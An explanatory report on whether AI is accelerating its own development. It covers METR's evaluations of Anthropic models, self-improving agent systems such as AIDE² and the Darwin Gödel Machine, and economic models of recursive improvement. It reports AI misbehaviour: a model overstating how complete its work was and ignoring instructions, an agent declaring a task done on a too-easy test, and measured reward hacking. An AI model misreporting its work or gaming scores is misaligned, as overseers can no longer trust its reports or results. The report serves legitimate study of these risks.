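Anthropic based its decision more on staff experience than on any test. Staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own research before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This evidence covers far more of the job than a benchmark can, but outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such decisions are ultimately a matter of "vibes". He thinks they usually turn out well, but he disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below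 the threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at the company.

METR tests Anthropic's models before release under an unpaid agreement. It drafts a summary, Anthropic can review and edit the text, and METR signs off on the final version. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

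For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also had ten working days of access to the model, and used three tests that cover quite different abilities:

- **Budget NanoGPT Speedrun** is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The clock shows immediately whether a change helped.
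- **Sunlight** requires an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.
- **Language Model Conceptual Argumentation** tests conceptual reasoning, using a dataset of arguments that people have rated.

Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own view that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers.

METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before Anthropic released it in November. METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards) "on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgment mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told it. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. For a broader view, it referred readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on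 much more information from inside the company.

METR is also running short of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

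### Checkable tasks and research judgement

In most of these evaluations, models did very well when they could measure whether a change worked, and noticeably worse when they had to decide what was worth doing or whether to trust a result.

In METR's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, up from two for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *METR*, an online profile of the organisation. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with those ideas, implement them and test them. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. Two months later, Mythos 5 did well on the hard software tasks, but on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered.

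Anthropic's researchers reported similar problems with Mythos 5.1 in daily use. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified and ignored key instructions. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working. Anthropic considers these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models.

In RSI Arena, a public benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a 60-question test for the model it was building. When the model got 59 right, the agent declared the job finished after 12 of the 144 hours, with 981 GPU-hours unused. The model had closed only 41 percent of the gap to NVIDIA's, so the test was far too easy. Two other agents used about 1,000 GPU-hours each and produced models that people liked less.

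The mid-training task in Singularity-Bench required the most judgement, because agents could not see the final benchmarks and had to design their own experiments to choose the data. Five of the 11 agents did worse than a mixture that gave every data set an equal share, and four did worse than if they had skipped mid-training. Opus 5.5, however, had its largest win on this task, so at least one model could do well without a visible score.

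A clear measure helps an agent partly because it lets the agent quickly discard ideas that fail. In a speedrun, an agent with poor ideas can try fifty of them and keep the two that work. It can't do that if each attempt takes weeks, or if nobody can tell which result was better. This fits METR's conclusion that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

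The more AI research resembles a speedrun, the less weak judgement would hold back self-improvement. Work on making training faster or models cheaper to run gives quick, reliable feedback, and agents already match or beat established human-built systems on some of it. A new design for a frontier model is harder to test, because small experiments may mislead and a full one may use much of a laboratory's computing power. A system with mediocre judgement could therefore make large gains in efficiency while people still chose the direction of research, and those gains would free computing power for more experiments. Running more experiments can partly make up for choosing them badly, but only for questions that small experiments can answer.

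## How can a test show that improvement feeds on itself?

A good score on a research benchmark shows that an agent can do research, but not that its work would make the next agent better at research. A test of recursion has to follow a system through several rounds of changing itself. Each improved version must make the next improvement, and gains must recur, since one successful change may be luck. The gains must also hold on tasks that were not used to decide which changes to keep, because a system can become good at the selection test and no better at anything else.

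For improvement to speed up, each version must also be better than the last at making improvements. Evaluators can check this by running the same process twice, once with the new version making the changes and once with the old one.

### A research agent that rewrites research agents

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. It has an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner agent, and each round has five steps:

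1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of AI research tasks. Each has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both model calls and the cost of running code.
3. It sees a public score while it works, and submits one solution per task.
4. Hidden data produce a second score for each solution, and the average of these is the version's grade.
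5. If the grade beats the best so far, the next round starts from this version.

The tasks involve training models, solving programming-contest puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer agent throughout, Gemini 3 Flash ran every version of the inner agent, and only the inner agent's harness changed.

Srikanth and colleagues set four criteria: repeated improvements, a fixed evaluation budget, generalization to new tasks, and comparison with a strong baseline built by people. In the test of repeated improvement, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites over eight days, and seven were good enough to keep. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs yielded two and four such rewrites.

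Because the budget is fixed, a version can't get a better grade by spending more, but it can use the money more efficiently. The original agent put its whole history into each prompt, while the final version used short summaries. On two benchmarks, the final version's prompts ended up about 50 times smaller, which left more money for other attempts.

To test the other two criteria, the researchers ran four versions on benchmarks they had not used for selection. The human-built agent is Weco's own product, which took two years to develop. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table except the last.

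| Test | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Reward hacking | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

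The final version clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench and roughly tied with it on FML-Bench, where the standard errors are about one percentage point. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task, but it comes from three runs of that one task.

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Here, agents wrote small GPU programs that looked fast in isolation, and the researchers checked whether they were still fast inside a real training run. The final version beat the human-built agent by only three cases out of 38. The fall from 55 to 32 percent is more convincing, and the grade did not directly reward it.

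The final version also patches a scoring script that had failed every test case in a task whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the script when it could have exploited it. But a candidate's code could therefore change the candidate's own grade, and some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair. The patch can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

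A larger problem is that the human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. Each successful version only became the code that this agent edited in the next round. The run therefore meets the study's four criteria but is not recursive self-improvement in the sense used here.

In a separate experiment, which they call an "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues had an improved version do the editing. They put version 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and the human-built agent in charge for another three. Both groups started by editing version 47, and they finished with nearly identical average grades of 0.780 and 0.782. With version 47 in charge, the runs got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. But the runs varied too much to establish a real difference in speed, and the researchers considered more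 runs too expensive. The test showed that an improved agent can improve its own code about as well as the human-built one can, but not that it does so better.

### An agent that edits itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the improved agent makes the next change. The system started with a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent's failures suggest a new feature, which the agent then adds to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

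After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, up from 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² (main run) |
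|---|---|---|
| What changes | A coding agent's tools and workflow | A research agent's search method, memory and prompts |
| What stays fixed | The model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents | Both models, the outer agent and the rule for accepting changes |
| Who makes the next change | An agent from the archive | The human-built agent |
| What judges a change | Coding benchmarks | Hidden scores on AI research tasks |

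Some of the gains carried over to other models and tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used in the run, the evolved harness scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the original harness. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the original's 20 percent.

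The most relevant evidence for recursion comes from a Darwin Gödel Machine control in which the original agent made every modification. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the self-editing version kept improving. This suggests that better agents were also better at making further changes, which the ignition test failed to show. The results may differ because the Darwin Gödel Machine's control used a deliberately basic agent, while version 47 of AIDE² had to beat a product that engineers had refined for two years.

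Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself. Later systems rely less on this assumption. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

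### What the gains add up to

Suppose the first round of improvement brings a gain *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the one before. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*)

With a first gain of 10 percent and *r* = 0.5, the rounds bring 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on, and the total never exceeds 20 percent. This counts every gain as a share of the starting level. If each gain applies to the already improved system, the limit is about 21 percent. With *r* = 0.9, the simple sum approaches 100 percent. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

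A constant *r* is a simplification. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) gives an example in which gains shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the round. If the first gain is 10 percent, the next three are 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent. The sum of the gains still grows without limit, but so slowly that it takes over 12,000 rounds to reach 100 percent.

A test of recursion should record how long each round of improvement takes as well as how much capability it adds. If every round takes six months, capability can grow enormously but can't become infinite by any fixed date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then. Even in theory, it could become infinite by then only if the rounds shortened quickly towards zero. If the first round took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four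 years. Real rounds can't keep shortening like this, because training and testing set a minimum length.

The AIDE² results look more like *r* below 1. On three of the four outside benchmarks, nearly all the improvement came by version 47. On ALE-Bench, the first 47 steps added 177 points and the next 38 added 77. But the outer agent never changed in that run, so the results could not show any improvement in the ability to improve.

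The choice of scale can also change the answer. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A program that gains 100 rating points in every round has *r* = 1 on that scale, which looks steady. But its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each round, so *r* is about 1.8 when measured in odds, which looks explosive. Percentage scores on benchmarks have a similar problem, and they also stop at 100.

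### A reproduction number for improvement

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a scale based on cost. Capability rises when a fixed set of research tasks becomes cheaper to complete to the same standard, at fixed prices. He then defines a reproduction number for improvements, similar to the one for replicas:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later AI research. *χ* is the share of this benefit that reaches a successor system after testing, training and deployment. *σ* is how quickly further progress becomes harder as capability rises.

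For example, suppose research tasks become about 10 percent cheaper. This could make later research 30 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost, leaving 15 percent. Meanwhile, the next advance is 20 percent harder because the easy ideas have run out. *R* is then about 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, so the effect of the improvement fades over successive development cycles. If none of the gain were lost, *R* would be 1.5 and the effect would grow.

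In this model, more staff and more chips speed up progress without changing *R*, because they speed up the feedback and the rise in difficulty by the same factor. The pace of progress therefore doesn't show whether improvement is amplifying itself. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, *R* never reaches 1, but feedback still makes an advanced level of AI arrive 22 years earlier. Thresholds based on pace, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, could miss the point at which improvement begins to amplify itself.

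A laboratory that measured only its own *R* could also miss self-amplifying improvement. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have an *R* of 1.1, although neither would amplify its own improvements alone.

The model assumes that one number can describe research capability and that *a*, *χ* and *σ* change slowly compared with the development cycle. An *R* above 1 describes only the present, and progress can become harder until *R* falls below 1 again. To estimate it, researchers would need to know:

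- how much a better model raises research productivity when staff and computing power stay the same
- what share of that benefit reaches the next model
- how fast the cost of further progress rises
- how long an improvement takes to come back as better research
- how much each laboratory gains from the others

Existing data do not separately identify the first three. The ignition test was a small attempt at something like the first, but its six runs were too few even for a change to a harness.

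In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use existing data to estimate how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, so the feedback is roughly 60 percent as strong as it would need to be.

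They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that the effect has recently been growing. Two of the economists said in a METR (2026) note that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one part of model development. If that part accounts for half the cost of training, making it free would only halve the total. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI also improved the other half. Such surges seem most likely in work that is easy to check, where agents already do best.

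### Does scarce computing power limit the returns?

AI research takes both thinking and experiments. More or better automated researchers can do more thinking, but they can't run more experiments without more chips. If the number of experiments limits progress, even a million highly capable automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion reply that thinking can partly replace computing power. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and predict what would happen at full scale. A researcher who can learn from an experiment a thousandth of the usual size can run a thousand of them with the computing power normally used for one.

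Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the "elasticity of substitution". In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 means that 100 times as much thinking, with the same computing power, yields only about twice the research effort, and further thinking adds almost nothing. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase yields about 30 times the effort. With computing power fixed, more thinking can raise research effort without limit only if the elasticity is at least 1.

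Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the prices of both between 2014 and 2024. When they measured raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes. They then measured how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, since these get more expensive as models grow. The elasticity was then about zero, which means extra thinking doesn't help without extra experiments.

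The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and neither is strong evidence. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. The two figures may measure different things, but this uncertainty affects Whitfill and Wu's second estimate most, because that estimate uses the assumed ratio to calculate how many large experiments each company could run.

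Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. Even if computing power turns out to be the limit, it might grow, because more capable AI earns money that can buy more chips. This feedback would be slower, though, because building data centres and power supplies takes much longer than changing software.

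### Can agents build the tests they need?

Every system above relied on people to decide what counts as better. A system that kept improving on its own would eventually need new tests, because it would outgrow the old ones or move into areas they don't cover. Full benchmarks are also too expensive to run after every small change.

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design cheaper substitutes. Nine agents each had three hours, $100 for their own model calls and $100 for trial runs. Each had to build an automatically graded test of at least 100 questions covering coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers ran the finished tests on 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks. They had kept nine of the models, and the results of eight of the benchmarks, hidden from the agents.

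The best tests ordered about 75 percent of model pairs the same way the benchmarks did. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the benchmarks' own rankings differ enough to limit any test to 91 percent. The simple baseline was a set of 120 questions drawn at random from public sources that people had chosen. Of the eight agents whose tests ran on every model, only four ordered the models better than this baseline did.

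Claude Fable 5.1 best reproduced the scores of the benchmarks that agents could see, but Grok 4.7 did best on the hidden ones. Grok weighted its questions to fit the few models it could test, so six of its 20 office-work questions carried almost all the weight. Equal weights would have matched the benchmarks' scores better. Even so, Grok's test ranked models most accurately overall and was the cheapest to run.

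An accuracy of 75 percent in judging changes may be far too low for a system that improves itself, because most changes don't help. Suppose one proposed change in ten makes a system better by some amount and the other nine make it worse by the same amount. A test that judges 75 percent of changes correctly would accept 7.5 good changes and 22.5 bad ones out of every 100, so the system would get worse. The test would need to be right more than 90 percent of the time for the system to improve. These odds are plausible, since AIDE² kept only seven of its 99 proposals.

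Real changes differ in size, and the most harmful are often easy to spot. But two versions of one agent are usually much more alike than the 13 models in EvalResearchBench, so it is harder to tell which is better. A self-improving system could require a larger measured improvement before accepting a change, but it would then miss small improvements or need many more test runs to confirm them.

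## How much is AI speeding up the laboratories that build it?

AI companies already run a slow version of a self-improvement loop. Each model helps their staff build the next one, and people decide which changes to keep. Testing models one at a time can't show how much this speeds up progress, because the speedup also depends on how many copies a company runs, how much computing power it has for experiments and how well its researchers use the models. Some of the most useful models may also be unreleased.

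Evaluators have therefore begun to study whole companies. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity", and to combine the results into assessments of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. In a later study, METR examined how fast research was going at Anthropic only.

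### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

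METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

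The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Like the public index, it uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. In a simple version, a model with capability *c* passes a task of difficulty *d* with probability

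*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply success rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Fitting *c* and *d* to all available scores at once puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so nobody has to run every benchmark on every model.

To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The change in pace is the second slope divided by the first. With the break at October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By this estimate, Anthropic was making roughly two years of its earlier progress per year.

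The ratio can depend heavily on where the break goes. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted the trend with Claude Mythos Preview as the newest model. The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview. When few models follow the break, a single strong one can make the fitted line steep. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, was close to the old trend again.

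More evidence was available by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

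METR also analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are misleading and 1.9 is nearer the truth for Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and 1.4 would be a modest speedup, whereas 1.9 would be nearly a doubling.

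Another weakness is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Under the formula above, a rise from 95 to 98 percent counts for as much capability as a rise from 50 to 72 percent, so when a model is near the top of a test, a few badly written questions can change its estimated capability considerably. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best, and METR says it is uncertain how the scores relate to broader real-world abilities.

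### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A new training method can make AI capabilities improve faster without any help from AI. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

METR has looked at the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised that possibility in the spring of 2026, cautioning against reading much into Mythos Preview because it was one data point and extra training computing power might explain it. The explanation was plausible because Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, so it could afford more chips.

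METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speedup in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good those reasons are. METR also gave no separate figures for the different stages of model training.

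METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving away information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

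The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it.

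Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism even without payment.

Anthropic's own interest is less obvious. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was preparing to go public and that its chief executive had called in September for AI companies to slow down. Faster progress may attract investors, but it also triggers obligations under the company's safety policy.

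### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI progress runs at twice its normal pace, largely because of automation. The company describes how close it is to this threshold in its Risk Reports, and METR has twice reviewed the section on automated research.

The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but found the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what the report presented. It mainly criticized a survey of staff who used the model, which had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report considered only full automation, and not the possibility that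 research might speed up substantially before then.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. For Opus 4.6, METR could also cite its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

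By August, the main issue was the possibility that METR had said was missing. Anthropic's public Risk Report acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3.

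In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It was less sure than Anthropic that they fell short of the threshold, which is meant as an early warning and not as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. The positions since then have moved quickly:

| When (2026) | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public Risk Report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
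| Early November | Anthropic, share-offering documents | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra, in a personal capacity | Already crossed |
| November | Anthropic, on releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model is below it |
| November | Mowshowitz, on Mythos 5.2 | Disagrees with Anthropic |
| 10 November | Anthropic, stock-market filing | Met, based on what it expects from future models |

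Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic's last two positions can be consistent because its policy covers both progress the company has observed and progress it expects. Mythos 5.2 could be below the threshold while its planned successors are not.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the current pace with. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past. One of the conditions in the policy instead compares its pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Suppose progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by

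2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

For AI alone to double the pace, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is barely within METR's confidence interval. Cotra reads the policy as requiring a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's central estimates satisfy that reading but not the stricter one, in which AI alone must double the pace. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either answer.

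### Staff surveys

Before METR's assessment, much of the public evidence came from asking staff how much AI helped them. In late 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median speedup of 2 and a mean above 3 with Claude Opus 4.5, according to figures quoted by wunan, a LessWrong user. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By November, staff were informally reporting about 12 times, according to Cotra.

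Anthropic expected the true figure in March to be somewhat below 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question, say how long people had spent answering it, and state what its leaders believed the real speedup to be. These are basic requirements, and the time spent matters because a person who takes ten seconds to compare this month's work with an imaginary month without AI can give only a rough estimate.

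In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. wunan cites the trial as evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

The 2025 result is now out of date but has been hard to replace. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its new data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who had several agents working at once.

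Speed may be the wrong thing to measure, even if the measurement is accurate. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what a person's team or leadership would find worthwhile. Speed figures can overstate AI's benefit if people use it for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have been assigned to that work for four years, so Anthropic did not save four years of research. Speed figures can also understate the benefit when AI lets people take on more valuable tasks than before.

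### Lines of code and the share of work done by AI

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

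In a note from July, METR (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. If coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output has risen by a factor of *M*, then a standard economic model gives a total gain of

*M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, researchers would get 2.83 times as much done. METR found that all the models it considered gave a gain above 2, even if only coding sped up.

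The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the gain falls to 2. The model also assumes that researchers can substitute code for other work. If every project instead needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would have no use for eight times as much code. Speeding up coding alone could at most double their output, even if coding took no time.

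The share of code written by AI, such as "80 percent of code", is an even weaker measure of acceleration. It doesn't measure whether the project finished sooner or how long someone spent checking the code. It also can't go above 100 percent, so it will stop rising even if research keeps getting faster.

The share of research that AI leads would be a more informative measure if people agreed on what "leading" means. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a trend is only as reliable as the classification of tasks behind it, and the last few percent of tasks may be the hardest to automate.

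Anthropic has tested one part of leading research, the choice of what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in the wrong direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then compared Claude's proposed next step with the researcher's. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. The rise suggests that Claude's judgement has improved, but because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the results don't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general.

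### Why a fast researcher doesn't mean equally fast progress

Staff who report a speedup of 12 and an index that shows 1.9 can both be accurate, because the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for writing code and analysing data and four for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the coding and analysis four times faster, they take a day and a half. The project then takes five and a half days, which is about 1.8 times faster overall.

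In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speedup is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.6 and *s* = 4, this is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15), or 1.8.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI has made a task fast, making it even faster adds little to a laboratory's overall speed. If AI makes 60 percent of the work 4 times faster, increasing that to 10 times helps less than extending the fourfold speedup to 90 percent of the work. A company that wants to know whether it is about to accelerate should therefore watch more for AI taking over new kinds of work than for further gains on work AI already does well.

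Finishing projects sooner is not the same as making progress faster. Cotra works backwards in three steps from doubled progress to the speedup researchers would need.

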